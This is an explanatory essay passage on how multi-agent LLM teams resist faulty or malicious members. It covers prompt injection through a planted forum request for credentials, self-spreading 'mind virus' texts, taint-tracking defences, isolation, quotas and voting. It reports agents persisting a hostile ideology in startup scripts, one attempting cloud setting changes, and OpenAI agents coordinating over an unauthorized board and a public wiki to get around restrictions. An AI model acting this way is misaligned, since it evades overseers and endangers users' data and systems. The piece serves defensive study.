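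Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, found that extra links between agents make a team more resilient. They built teams from 30 random graphs and asked them for legal chess moves. In each round, every agent had the same probability *p* of giving a random answer. They measured resilience as the team's average accuracy over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, divided by its accuracy when *p* is 0.

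For example, a team whose accuracy is 80%, 76%, 68%, 50%, 30% and 10% as *p* rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 has a resilience of about 0.67. Resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. It also depended on the layout, since a hierarchical team did better than a centralized one with the same number of agents and links. However, dividing by *F*(0) hides the team's initial accuracy, so a team that was right half the time at every error rate would get a perfect score of 1.

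*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is an older comparison, first released in 2024, that used existing team designs instead of abstract graphs. It used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues made one member unreliable either by rewriting its role so that it would make errors its colleagues were unlikely to notice, or by replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages with wrong ones.

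| Structure | Designs tested | Unreliable member | Member giving the final result | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | Debater or solver | Judge or critic | 5.5% |
| Flat, with two-way links | Camel, SPP | Assistant or programmer | User or main assistant | 10.5% |
| Linear, with one-way links | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | Coder | Tester | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of error, but it doesn't show that hierarchy itself protects a team. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the judge seeing several answers to the same question, which gives it an alternative when one debater is wrong. In the linear teams, only one agent writes the code. The unreliable member was also never the judge, so the experiment didn't test the case in which a hierarchy is weakest.

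The designs were also tested on different tasks. Both hierarchical designs did programming, mathematics, translation and text grading, while one flat design and one linear design did only programming. Errors hurt programming most, with an average fall of 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. The difference in tasks may therefore have made the flat and linear structures look worse than they are.

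The difference between random and deliberate faults explains part of the disagreement between *ResMAS* and *NetSafe*. Random answers rarely agree with each other, and an agent that fails in one round may be right in the next, so most links soon carry good answers again. A deliberate attacker repeats the same claim and argues for it. *Colosseum* (2026) tested such repetition in meeting-scheduling teams where several adversaries kept making the same false claim about one colleague. In most of the graphs, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries, but the effect on the schedules was smaller than the effect on beliefs.

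But the kind of fault can't explain all the results. Huang and colleagues' unreliable members also erred persistently, and were told to hide their errors in half of the tests, yet flat teams with two-way links held up better than one-way chains. In *NetSafe*, teams with more links between honest members did better even against a deliberate attacker. The attacker's position and whether another member could do the same job seem to matter at least as much as whether the fault was random. The studies also used different models, tasks and scores, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the kind of fault.

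An organization can't rely on a general ranking of communication graphs. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, a study presented at ICML 2026, compared designs for teams of web agents by how well the teams did their work and resisted attacks. In a post about the study, the researchers write that they had expected a given design choice to either help or harm consistently across environments, but it did not. They recommend testing each team as a whole.

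### What happens when members never talk

Cutting every link between members stops errors from spreading among them, but it also stops them from correcting each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming. The teams had no deliberately untrustworthy member, so the errors were the agents' own mistakes.

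In independent teams, members work alone and a final step joins their outputs. In centralized teams, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In decentralized teams, members debate each other. Hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some direct messages between members. All four types of team had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task.

| Team | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to a single agent | "Error amplification" | Reasoning turns |
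|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The figures of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how much more often the teams failed than a single agent. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the tokens in the run logs, and call them "trace-level" figures in the revised version of their paper, which covers 260 combinations of model, team and task set. They put the ratio of failure rates at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates give 1.18 for independent teams and roughly 1 for the rest, as the table shows.

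The 17.2 is puzzling even as a measure of extra work, because Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures in independent teams. They also found that the amplification figure had no significant effect on performance by itself (*p* = 0.658), although it did in combination with how well a single agent did the task. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a journal version of the work. Its abstract includes the combined effect but neither 17.2 nor 4.4.

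The independent teams were also unusually weak by design. The final step pasted the members' outputs together without comparing, voting on or checking them, so a wrong output went straight into the result. The poor completion rate of 37.0% is therefore evidence against merging unchecked work, but not against having members work separately before somebody compares their answers.

How much talking helped depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents could study separate sources and combine their findings, centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents. On a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than single agents, by 39% to 70%. An agent used its budget on messages about an item it could have made itself after looking up the recipe.

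### Drafts before discussion

A team can also control when members talk. The orchestrator gives each member the task and the agreed facts, then holds back all messages between members until every draft is in or a time limit has passed. It saves the drafts where no member can change them, and only then lets members communicate. The time limit stops an untrusted member from blocking the team by never submitting a draft.

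An untrusted member cannot use messages to influence drafts its colleagues write before the discussion, though all of them may still read the same planted page. The orchestrator can also use the drafts to see who changed position after the discussion, which gives it a reason to examine what persuaded them.

Having agents draft answers independently helps only if the system uses those drafts later. In *NetSafe*, every agent first answered alone, and the honest agents in the star network were right 95.0% of the time on factual questions. After nine exchanges, their accuracy had fallen to 66.8% because each revised answer replaced the previous one. An orchestrator that kept the drafts and compared them with the final answers could have noticed the change.

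Under this rule, members may repeat the same work, and none can benefit from a colleague's discovery while drafting. The rule also doesn't suit steps that depend on each other. In the shop's team, the programmer, the tester and the reviewer can each write down a likely cause of the double charges before they talk, but the tester can't test a change that the programmer hasn't written. The programmer also has to learn about the payment supplier's new ten-second delay at some point, and only the reader has seen it.

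Limiting the number of rounds is easier, and the results in *NetSafe* show how much accuracy it would have preserved. On factual questions, the honest members of the star lost 6.3 percentage points of accuracy after one exchange, 10.6 after two and 28.2 after nine. In mathematics, the fully linked team's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.6% after two exchanges despite the attacker, then fell to 85.8% by the ninth. Discussion may have helped more in mathematics than on factual questions because members can check a colleague's calculation.

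Two exchanges would have been a reasonable limit for that team, but the right number depends on the model and the task. In the MADBench debates, extra rounds made little difference. A limit also doesn't protect against an untrustworthy agent at the centre of a star network, which can reach every other agent in one round.

### Shared stores that members search when they choose

Members can put their findings in a shared store and look things up when they need them, instead of messaging particular teammates. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents such a system, ScaleMAS, whose agents have no fixed roles and never write to one another directly.

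An agent publishes a finding to a shared store with a short explanation and references to the earlier findings it used. Other agents can search the store by topic or open a particular finding. Each search returns a limited number of results, so an agent doesn't have to read more as the team grows. The search ranks results by relevance and by how often later findings cite them. Findings do not show their author, and nobody can edit or delete them.

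A shared store has similar reach to a fully linked team, because every member can find what another publishes with a single search. But members choose when to search, so an agent can form its own view first. ScaleMAS doesn't require agents to form a view first, but an orchestrator could add the draft rule by letting members publish at any time and search only after submitting a draft.

Qi and colleagues measured what agents gain from seeing each other's work. They gave each of four agents a private store that held only its own findings, and compared the results with those from a shared store. The agents ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

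| Task | Shared store | Private stores | No store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 55.1% | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Mathematical proofs | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Software repairs | 80.0% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Finding contradictions in documents | 10.0% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

Isolation thus lowered these honest teams' performance by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. On web research, the agents relied on each other more as the team grew. The share of correct answers that drew on a key document found by another agent and never opened by the answering agent rose from 9% with two agents to 24% with eight.

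Qi and colleagues then added an agent that failed at every step. On the task of finding contradictions, seven healthy agents scored 19.4% both with and without it. DeLM, a rival system in which all the agents read one shared text, fell below 1% when one of its agents failed. Qi and colleagues suggest that DeLM's score fell because the failure disrupted how it divides the task.

ScaleMAS also coped well with agents that kept dropping out. When each of eight agents missed 80% of its steps at random, the group still solved 22.0% of the proofs, while a single agent that missed steps at the same rate solved 2.0%. AOrchestra lost more than half its score when agents missed only 20% of their steps because, like a star network, it could not work without its central coordinator.

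The permanently failing agent was about as harmless as a bad member can be. It returned only error messages and published nothing, so the other agents had nothing false to read from it, and none of them was waiting for its work. The result shows that the store can tolerate a missing member, but it provides little evidence about how the store would handle one that lies.

A lying member could publish a plausible finding, and the store would treat it like any other. Citations were a good guide to quality among honest agents. In the web research runs, 85% of the most-cited fifth of findings had contributed to a correct answer, compared with 29% of the least-cited fifth. But the ranking rewards reuse, so a false finding that honest members believed and built on would rise too. References let anyone using a finding trace what it rests on. But the store hides authors, so members couldn't discount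 the reader's findings even if the orchestrator had warned them about the reader.

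## Limiting what messages, memory and tools can do

Cutting the link between the reader and the programmer doesn't solve the shop's problem, because somebody still has to tell the programmer about the ten-second delay, and the planted request can travel in the same summary. The team therefore also needs a rule that a message may supply information but may not grant permission. The programmer can use the information about the delay to choose between repairs it already had permission to make. It never had permission to send the payment credentials to an outside address, and a colleague's message can't grant it. Permissions come from the user and the developers, and the team keeps them where no member can edit them.

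Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of the boundaries inside agent systems, that a message from another agent should be "a bounded contribution rather than an unverified control signal".

Taking tools away from most members does not enforce this rule by itself. In the MADBench bank task, only the orchestrator could pay, and it paid the old bill because it treated the members' recommendation as permission.

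The rule also doesn't protect against false information. If the reader falsely reports a 100-second delay, the programmer can write a bad fix without breaking the rule.

A team can enforce the rule with a warning in the recipient's prompt, a fixed format that leaves no room for requests, or a program outside the model that checks every action. The table shows how each would handle the reader's summary.

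| Part of the summary | Warning | Fixed format | Program that checks actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True delay of ten seconds | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives, marked untrusted |
| Planted request for the credentials | Arrives, and the programmer may or may not refuse | Has no field, so it does not arrive | May arrive, but the program blocks the sending |
| False delay of a hundred seconds | Arrives | Arrives | Arrives, marked untrusted |
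| Useful fact that nobody expected | Arrives | Has no field, so it is lost | Arrives, marked untrusted |

### A warning in the prompt

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how warnings affect a team's safety and willingness to cooperate. They simulated a chemistry laboratory in which seven agents worked to improve the production of a crystalline material. The agents included a manager, a literature specialist, a safety consultant and a technician who operated a robot. Once work had started, the researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to make the robot run a reaction that would wreck the laboratory. They never sent it to the manager, whose orders carry extra authority, or to the technician, who might have obeyed at once without spreading it.

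They tried four defences, each applied to all seven agents. One was a general warning to look out for suspicious messages, and another also asked agents to alert their colleagues. The other two started each agent with a false memory of having received a malicious message and refused it, with one version adding that the agent had then alerted the others. The remembered incident was unrelated to the attack. In one example, someone had asked for the laboratory's microscopes to be sent to an outside address.

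Each combination of model and defence went through 36 simulations. Robustness is the share of simulations that ended without an explosion. Cooperation is the share of harmless but unusual instructions that agents followed in a separate test, in which they had a realistic message history. The table gives the average for five OpenAI models from 2024 and the results for one of them, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

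| Defence | Robustness, average | Cooperation, average | Robustness, GPT-4o | Cooperation, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 80.6% | 91.7% |
| Warning | 87.2% | 52.3% | 100% | 26.1% |
| Warning, with alerts to colleagues | 87.8% | 60.7% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Memory of refusing and alerting | 90.0% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

The warnings raised the laboratory's safety by about 11 percentage points but lowered cooperation by 26 to 35 points. The planted memories improved safety by a similar amount without a measured drop in cooperation. One likely reason is that a memory gives the agent an example of what to refuse, while a general warning leaves it to decide what is suspicious, and unusual instructions can easily seem so. The experiment did not test this explanation.

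The models behind these averages also differed widely. The memory of refusing left GPT-4o mini's robustness unchanged at 50%, and the two warnings lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 86.1% to 72.2% and 66.7%. Anyone choosing between these defences would have to test them on the model in use. Peigné and colleagues also point out that following odd instructions is only a proxy for working well together, and they did not measure whether the warned laboratory made worse crystals.

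A warning worked much better in a newer experiment. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied texts that persuade an agent to adopt an idea or carry out an action, and then to pass the text on. In one setup, pairs of agents exchanged messages, then the software wiped the conversation and left only the agents' files. Each newly affected agent then met a fresh one, so a text could survive only if agents saved and repeated it. Without a warning, when a text called for an action, the first carrier passed it on in 61% of meetings.

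The researchers then added one paragraph describing self-spreading patterns of thought to the fresh agents' standing instructions, and the spread stopped. It did not resume when the researchers developed new texts to target the warned agents. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded its partner to delete the text from the partner's files.

The two findings are compatible, because the warnings and the attacks differed. Peigné and colleagues warned in general terms about attempts to get around an agent's rules. The 2026 warning described the exact attack, which is also easy to recognize because a self-spreading text has to include a request to pass it on. The 2026 study also used newer models, mainly Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. A warning about self-spreading ideas might not help the shop at all, because the request planted on the supplier's forum page is only for credentials.

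The 2026 result from Papadopoulos and colleagues shows that a warning can stop one kind of attack, but they report no test of how much the warning interferes with honest work. A warned agent might, for example, hesitate over a legitimate message such as "tell everyone that the delay is now ten seconds".

Another weakness of warnings is that they depend on the model to apply them. Even without a warning, models varied widely in their resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the texts and warned its partners, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

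### A fixed format

A fixed format takes the decision away from the recipient. The shop's developers could give the reader a form with three fields: the delay as a whole number of seconds from 1 to 600, the page it came from (chosen from a list of pages the reader opened), and whether the supplier wrote that page (yes or no). The software that delivers messages rejects anything else, so the programmer learns the delay but never sees the planted request.

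Limiting messages to small fields works because such fields can't hold an instruction. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information and a whole number up to 600 carries about nine, while a paragraph of free text carries thousands. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks data types by how much they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A team can then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source where it would refuse a sentence, but adding even one free-text comment field would undo the protection.

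Even a one-bit message can do harm if a serious action depends on it. For example, a tester could falsely report that every test passed, and the message would still fit the format. The format therefore suits facts that somebody can check, or choices in which every option is acceptable.

The main drawback is lost information. If the forum page also mentions that the supplier will shut down an old payment address next week, the form has no field for it. Developers can add fields as they learn what matters, but they can't foresee everything. It is unclear how many tasks would fail as a result, because Costa and colleagues tested a version of their system without typed answers, which they had found unnecessary for most of the test tasks.

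### A program that tracks taint and blocks actions

The strictest enforcement doesn't depend on whether the model recognizes an attack. Fides, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. One label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and another records who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both pieces may read it.

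They built Fides for a single agent. In the shop's team, the same method would work as follows:

1. The tool that fetches the forum page marks its text as untrusted.
2. The reader has that text in front of it when it writes its summary, so the system marks the summary as untrusted too.
3. The system stores the summary under a name, such as "summary 1", and shows the programmer only the name.
4. The programmer asks a separate model, which has no tools, to find the delay in "summary 1". The system stores the answer under another name, still marked as untrusted.
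5. The programmer tells a tool to put that stored answer into the payment settings. It can do this without seeing the answer.
6. Before any tool with real consequences runs, a program checks the labels. It blocks the call if untrusted text could have influenced the choice of action, and it blocks a message if any recipient lacks permission to read the contents.

If the programmer opened the summary and tried to send the credentials, both checks would stop it. The check on recipients also works when nobody has attacked the team, for example when a faulty programmer pastes the credentials into an ordinary email.

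Costa and colleagues tested Fides on 97 AgentDojo tasks, using GPT-4o and the most effective attack against that model. The completion rates below are unweighted averages over the four task environments.

| Single agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 84% | 72% |
| Labels and checks only, untrusted text visible | 0 | 42% | 39% |
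| Fides without the checks | 21 | 61% | 52% |
| Fides with the checks | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Full protection thus lowered task completion by 34 percentage points, although the attacks then made no difference. About 24 of those points were lost before the checks blocked anything, mainly because the model got confused about stored names or made unnecessary calls. (The paper's introduction gives this part of the loss as 6.3%, but its results show 23.7 points.) Such mistakes should become rarer with better models. Fides completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

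Better models won't eliminate the remaining task failures, because some tasks require what the rule forbids. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. Once the agent has read the file, Fides blocks the payment. Asking the user to confirm would allow the agent to complete these tasks, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and can be deceived themselves.

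The zero in the table also depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A real shop doesn't know these places in advance. It could mark everything from outside as untrusted, but would then block more honest work.

An agent can still judge badly when the labels are correct. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if a recent payment looked suspicious. Fides had hidden the payment descriptions because they were untrusted, so the agent saw only amounts and dates. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without finding out what the payment was for. This broke no rule, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed. Hidden text can also mislead the model that reads it, for instance into returning an empty summary.

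Spreading labels are a bigger problem in a team. If the programmer opens the untrusted summary, everything it writes afterwards becomes untrusted too. In a fully linked team, one round of ordinary messages would taint all five members, so none of them could take an action with consequences. The team avoids this only if members pass on stored names instead of text, or if it can rebuild a clean version of a tainted message. In the shop's case, the programmer may also have to see the delay to choose the right repair. A typed field that reveals only the number is a reasonable compromise.

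Fides borrows its separate model without tools from a pattern Simon Willison proposed. CaMeL is a similar system, and Jing and colleagues list it among several designs that enforce boundaries through their structure instead of through prompts. CaMeL's first author also led the work on AgentDojo.

### Separate memory, credentials, files and networks

A program that checks tool calls can't stop a member that gets around the tools. Agents in a coding team often share one machine, and Papadopoulos and colleagues note that an attacker who controls one such agent has access to the machine and doesn't need to persuade the others. In their coding experiment, six agents shared a workspace. When Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted a hostile ideology, some wrote it into shared files and a startup script so that it would persist. More serious steps were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent tried to change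 settings in the cloud service that hosted the machine.

The remedy is to give each member only what its job requires. For the shop, that could look like this:

| Member | Network | Files | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Pages on an approved list | Its own notes | None |
| Log analyst | None | Payment records, read only | None |
| Programmer | None | Its own copy of the code | None |
| Tester | The supplier's test system | The programmer's copy, read only | Test account, through a tool |
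| Reviewer | None | The finished change, read only | None |

With this arrangement, the planted request would fail even if every member tried to carry it out, because no member holds the real credentials or can write to an outside address.

The tester can use an account without seeing its password or key. In their test of unsafe handovers, Wu and colleagues ran each agent in a container, a closed-off environment on a larger machine, with no access to outside networks. A small relay program outside the container passed the agent's requests to the AI model and added the secret key, so the agent had no key to give away. A compromised tester could still run pointless test payments, so the relay should accept only the kinds of request the job needs.

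Whatever else an agent can save to memory, only the developers should be able to edit its standing instructions. Many agents have a file of these instructions that the software loads at the start of every session, and some can edit the file themselves. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, 88% of affected agents had saved the self-spreading text in this file, and they passed it on in 55% of their next meetings. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never brought it up. The agents chose where to save the text, so those that put it in their standing instructions may have been more convinced by it. Even so, the difference is large, and an agent rarely needs to rewrite its own instructions to repair a payment system.

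Shared notes are harder to restrict because sharing information is often the reason for using a team. Jing and colleagues cite work in which attackers poisoned an agent's memory and later used it to extract data. They expect divided memory and separate privileges to remain effective longer than prompt filters, though this is their reading of the literature rather than a measurement. But honest ScaleMAS teams lost 3 to 8 points when their members could not see one another's findings. A compromise is to let members read shared notes but not edit or delete one another's, and to record who wrote each note and which sources it draws on.

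### Quotas for each member

A member can also harm the team by using up shared time, money or tool calls. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) tested how to stop this on a task from TeamBench, a set of tests for agent teams. A planner, an executor and a verifier had to complete a workflow using at most 20 commands in total. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and none was adversarial.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands attempted or used | Average progress |
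|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stated in the task | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 used | 0.860 |
| Running count shown to the agents | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 used | Not reported for this task |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 used, 1 to 32 more refused | 0.874 |
| Fixed quotas, 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 used | 0.960 |

Showing the agents the count cut their usage by more than half but rarely kept them within the limit. Enforcing the limit always kept them within it, and the teams made at least as much progress as before. Heng argues that each agent had good reasons for its own commands, but that no agent was responsible for the team's limit.

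The evidence is thin because it comes from one task, one model and five runs per arrangement. The high score for quotas also isn't directly comparable with the others, because the runs with a simple cut-off had to pass an extra check on the verifier's approval.

Quotas can keep an untrusted member from using up what the rest of the team needs, though this experiment didn't test that. A common limit of 20 test runs would cap the shop team's total use, but a compromised tester could use all 20 in a loop and leave the programmer none to test the repair. With quotas, the tester can waste only its own share. The drawback is that part of a share may go unused. If the verifier in the experiment needs only two of its six commands, the executor can't have the other four unless the orchestrator has a rule for moving them.

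An enforced limit also covers only what the software counts. In Heng's first attempt, the software tracked an internal tally that the task already kept within bounds, so the safeguard never refused anything that mattered. The teams issued between 22 and 67 commands despite a limit of 20.

In the same way, an approval can be applied to a version the reviewer never saw. Suppose the reviewer approves the programmer's change, and the programmer then edits it. The orchestrator finds an approval on file and releases the edited change, which nobody has reviewed. Heng created a similar situation in a simulated telephone company by altering a customer's record after the agent had read it but before it acted. Ordinary checks on whether the action was permitted let the agent proceed on the outdated figure in 10 of 10 runs. Software that stored what the agent had read and compared it with the current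 record prevented this in all 10. The shop should therefore attach each approval to one exact version of the change and check the version again at release.

### Separate tasks are not isolation

All these limits depend on members communicating only through channels the developers know about. Wu and colleagues checked whether this holds in systems that test AI agents, where each run has its own task and conversation and the runs aren't meant to cooperate. They examined 14 published setups, mostly by reading the code, and tested some of the possible channels.

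The clearest case involved mini-SWE-agent, a programming agent that runs its commands in Docker containers. By default, Docker connects containers to a common network. The researchers started two containers in the standard way, placed three freshly generated markers in one, and read all three from the other. After they disconnected the second container from the network, it could no longer read the markers but could still run its own commands.

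No AI model took part in the test, and the researchers gave the receiving container the other's address. The test shows that a channel existed, but not that agents would find or use it. The fix is easy, and other systems already had it. Harbor gave each run a separate network, and the same kind of transfer failed there. Inspect switches networking off in the containers it sets up.

Networks were only one possible channel between agents. Some tests on simulated websites used shared accounts, so one agent could see what another had written on a site, even in an earlier run. During scoring in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, separate attempts at the same task shared a workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's files.

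The shop's team could have the same gap. Its orchestrator might deliver messages over five links, while a default network adds ten more by connecting the five members' containers to one another. The developers can check for it by placing a marker in one container and trying to read it from each of the others. They can repeat the test with every shared folder, account and website that the members can write to.

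The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how much traffic an unplanned channel can carry. According to the reports that Wu and colleagues summarise, OpenAI's agents were assigned their tasks independently but exchanged information through an unauthorized message board. The research organizations METR and Redwood counted roughly 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

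It is unclear how so many agents first found the same board. They may have had another, unnoticed connection, received the same hint in their tasks, found the address on the public web or discovered the board independently. In a separate episode, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, where they exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. Separate containers and private networks would not have closed that channel, because any two agents that can write to the same public website can leave each other messages there.

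## Independent answers combined by vote

Formats and permissions can't stop the reader from reporting a hundred seconds instead of ten. If several members can answer a question independently, the orchestrator can take the majority answer.

### What one liar does to a majority

A team votes on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the repaired code still charges a customer twice. One member always votes wrong, and each honest member is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. A correct majority must therefore consist entirely of honest members.

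- With three members, both honest ones must be right, which has probability *p*².
- With five, at least three of the four honest members must be right: 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴.
- With seven, at least four of the six must be right: 15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶.

The table gives the results for *p* = 0.8. The last column shows what happens if the team picks one member at random and uses its answer.

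| Members | Vote, no liar | Vote, one liar | Random member, one liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 53.3% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 64.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 68.6% |

The three-member vote is right less often than a single honest agent, which is right 80% of the time. This holds for any *p* below 1, because *p*² is smaller than *p*. A five-member vote beats a single honest agent only if *p* is above about 0.77, and a seven-member vote only if *p* is above about 0.65.

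The comparison assumes that the team knows who is honest. If the shop already suspects the reader, it should leave the reader out of the vote. If any of the three might be the liar, voting is still better than trusting one chosen at random.

Ties are another problem when questions have many possible answers. *Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that when every member answers differently, voting systems pick an answer at random or take the first. If honest mistakes never match the liar's answer and the three-member team breaks ties at random, its accuracy rises from 64% to about 75%, still below 80%.

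### How many members a team needs

These figures assume that somebody trustworthy counts the votes. Lamport and colleagues proved that without such a person, if members can only send each other unsigned messages, more than two thirds of them must be honest for the honest ones to be sure of agreeing. A group with one liar therefore needs at least four members.

Three members are too few because the honest ones can end up with different values. In a team of only the reader, the programmer and the tester, the reader might tell the programmer that the delay is ten seconds, and the tester might then tell the programmer, "The reader told me thirty." The programmer can't tell whether the tester is lying about an honest reader or the reader gave them different numbers, because it receives the same messages in both cases. It has to use ten in case the reader is honest, and by the same reasoning a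 tester who really heard thirty has to use thirty. If the reader is the liar, the programmer therefore uses ten and the tester uses thirty, although both are honest.

Adding the log analyst solves this. The reader sends its number to the other three members, each of them relays it to the other two, and each uses the majority of the three numbers it holds. If the reader is honest and the tester lies, the programmer holds ten twice and the tester's false number once. If the reader sends everyone a different number, the three honest members still hold the same set of numbers, so they all reach the same result. Sharing one member's number this way takes nine messages, or 36 if all four members have one to share.

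Signatures that nobody can forge remove the two-thirds limit, because the tester could then show the programmer what the reader actually sent. A trusted orchestrator makes things simpler still. Each member sends it one vote, so nobody can tell different colleagues different things. If the honest members agree, they outvote *m* liars in any team of at least 2*m* + 1, and three members are enough for one liar. (A compromised orchestrator can of course ignore the count.)

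The condition that the honest members agree matters a lot. In the three-member vote above, the two honest members disagree 32% of the time and agree on the wrong answer another 4% of the time. Lamport and colleagues note that a few traitors can sway a vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That may be true of a choice between attack and retreat, but when members disagree about the supplier's delay, one side is mistaken.

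### Six bad members out of seven

The classical limit allows a team of seven to tolerate two liars. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, claim that a team of seven language-model agents can tolerate six. In their first maths experiment, a fully linked team with six "malicious" members got nine of ten questions right.

But the malicious members were just a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and weren't trying to deceive anyone. The honest member ran the stronger GPT-4o mini, and the researchers had picked ten questions per task that strong models answered well and weak ones badly. Even so, between 63% and 71% of the members' first answers in maths were right, depending on the communication graph. If the six malicious members had always been wrong, at most one in seven answers (14%) would have been right.

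The agents also faced an easier problem than the generals. A general who hears "attack" can't tell from the message whether it is genuine, but an agent that receives a calculation can redo it. One honest member with a convincing solution can therefore persuade several that are merely mistaken. The experiment also didn't require the members to agree at the end, and on average 19% of the fully linked team's final maths answers were still wrong. The result shows that agents can recognize a good answer among bad ones, which doesn't contradict the classical limit.

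Zheng and colleagues then built a voting system, CP-WBFT, that gives more weight to confident members. Each member states an answer and its confidence from 0 to 1, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The team then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

A liar can easily exploit this rule. If six members report a delay of ten seconds with confidence 0.95 and the seventh reports a hundred seconds with confidence 1, the team accepts the seventh member's answer. Lee and colleagues tested a member that always claimed full confidence. On problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the average accuracy of a fully linked team fell from 62% to zero.

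A second version of CP-WBFT estimates each member's confidence from its model's internal activations instead of asking for it, using a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the tests, one member in seven was right at the start, and the team chose the right answer every time in every graph. This estimate is probably harder for a member to fake than a stated number. However, whoever runs the vote needs access to the internals of every member's model, and the tests again used ten selected questions per task, with weaker models in place of liars.

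### Errors that honest members share

Members can make the same mistake even if they never exchange messages, because they run the same model or read the same page. A standard correction estimates the team's effective number of independent members.

Score each member 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For *n* independent members, the variance of the average score is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the correctness of every pair of members has correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The number of independent members that would give the same variance is therefore

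effective voters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The *n* members of a team count as *n* independent voters if their correlation ρ is 0, and as one voter if it is 1. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7 voters, and adding more members at that correlation cannot raise the total above 2.

The effect on a team with a liar is less obvious. Suppose the honest members all give the same answer on half the questions, and that answer is right 80% of the time. On the other half they answer independently, so ρ is 0.5.

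| Members, including one liar | Independent errors | Half of answers shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| 7 | 90.1% | 85.1% |

Sharing moves the vote's accuracy towards the 80% of a single honest member. This lowers accuracy for the team of seven but raises it for the team of three, where the liar decides the vote whenever the two honest members disagree.

Software engineers faced the problem of shared errors decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor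 missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, then ran each version on a million random inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 cases of two or more programs failing on the same input, but there were 1,255. Some parts of the problem were probably harder for everyone, since the students gave similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked what had caused them the most trouble.

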